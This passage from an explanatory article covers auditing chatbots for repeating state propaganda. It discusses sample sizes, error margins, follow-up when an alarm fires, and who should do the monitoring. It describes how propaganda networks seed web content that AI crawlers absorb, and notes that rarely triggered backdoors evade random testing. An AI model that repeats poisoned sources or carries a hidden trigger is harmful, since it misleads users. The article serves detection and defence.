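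Miller reports that the answers cited the foundation's content through 437 different links, across a group of sites that reinforced each other. The researchers also found that 98% of the operation's web pages placed no limit on how much text AI crawlers could extract.

The 16.6% rate is higher than Greene and Shapiro's, but the questions behind it were more likely to lead to bad sources. They came from one organisation's articles, and few reputable outlets would have covered such lurid claims. The scoring was also broader, since treating the foundation as one side of a debate counted against a model.

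OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested a model it had since retired and had offered only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished assistant. These are fair objections to applying the percentages to the companies' current chatbots. The results are still relevant because other businesses build products on the models that developers can access, and some of those products may lack the safeguards of the companies' own assistants.

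### How few claims widen the uncertainty

NewsGuard collected 450 answers, but they concerned only 15 claims, chosen from 207 false claims that it had traced to the Pravda network. A different 15 could have produced a different rate. Answers about the same claim tend to be alike, because the chatbots may retrieve the same pages, so 30 answers about one claim are worth fewer than 30 answers about different claims. Statisticians estimate how much evidence remains with this formula:

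effective number of answers = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of answers and m is the number per claim. The correlation ρ measures how alike the answers about one claim are, from 0 for no more alike than answers about different claims to 1 for identical. The margin of error around a measured rate p is then roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ effective number of answers)

which gives a range that should contain the true rate about 95% of the time. NewsGuard did not publish a correlation, so the table shows three possibilities.

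| Correlation between answers about the same claim | Effective number of answers | Range for a measured rate of 33.55% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 29% to 38% |
| 0.2 | 66 | 22% to 45% |
| 1 | 15 | 10% to 57% |

Even with a correlation of 0.2, the bottom of the range is well above the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, so the selection of claims probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Their figure is uncertain too, because it rests on only 13 prompts. They repeated each prompt to measure randomness, but three of the chatbots' answers differed only 3% to 4% of the time, so the repeats showed little about how those chatbots would handle other claims.

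Greene and Shapiro's 6,000 questions largely solve this problem, but a large sample does not correct mistakes in scoring. If 2% of answers really agreed with propaganda, and the software caught all of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would report about 7%, even with ten times as many answers. Human reviewers have to check a sample of the scores to find out how often the software is wrong.

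### What a clean result allows

Suppose a chatbot passes every question in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is approximately p = 3 ÷ n. A clean result on 300 questions therefore still allows a failure rate of about 1%, and on 6,000 questions, about 0.05%. At that rate, a chatbot that answered ten million similar questions would give about 5,000 false answers. If the 300 questions concerned only 15 claims, the tester may have to use 15 as n, and the limit rises to about 20%.

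The rule also assumes that the tester chose the questions at random from those that matter. Six thousand good answers about Ukraine provide almost no evidence about how the model answers questions on a small town's water. If the tester spread 6,000 questions evenly over 100 topics, each topic would get only 60, so a topic with no failures in the test could still have a true failure rate of 5%.

Backdoors are even harder to find this way. If a trigger appears in one of every ten million questions, a tester who samples users' questions at random needs about 30 million for a 95% chance of including it. A backdoor that is rarely triggered is still a risk, because an attacker who knows the trigger can use it at any time.

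Testers can find more failures by choosing questions where failures are likely, such as those based on new articles from known propaganda networks or on topics for which a search returns few reliable pages. The failure rate on these questions will be higher than the one ordinary users experience, so testers should report it separately.

### After an alarm

Most alarms in a large automated audit may be false. If software scores 6,000 good answers a month and wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to review 60 false alarms. Whoever finds a suspect answer should immediately save it, along with the model's version and settings and any retrieved pages. The reviewer should check that the claim is false, then repeat the question in new conversations and in different words.

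The next task is to trace the claim to its source and correct it there. If the claim could injure someone, the company should add a correction or stop the chatbot from answering that question during the investigation. After the fix, the testers should ask the original question again and add it to the regular test set.

### Who should do the monitoring

Developers can test a model before release, compare it with earlier versions and search its training data, but they have a commercial interest in favourable results. Deployers can see what their users ask and which pages the software retrieves. A hospital that offers a medical assistant is also better placed than the developer to know which false answers would be dangerous. However, a small deployer may not have the staff to run regular tests.

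Outside auditors can publish results that a company would prefer to keep private. Maristany de las Casas wants the European Commission to fund independent monitoring and AI companies to maintain a shared list of state-attributed sources. RSF has asked the EU to investigate ChatGPT and take action against the other chatbots that supplied sanctioned material.

Auditors usually lack the records needed to trace an answer or estimate how many people saw it. Alyukov and colleagues ask companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which would help show what share of questions involve data voids. Auditors also need to publish quickly, because a company may retire the model before the results appear. Greene and Shapiro propose giving journalists and civil society groups automated tools to run their own audits in nearly real time.
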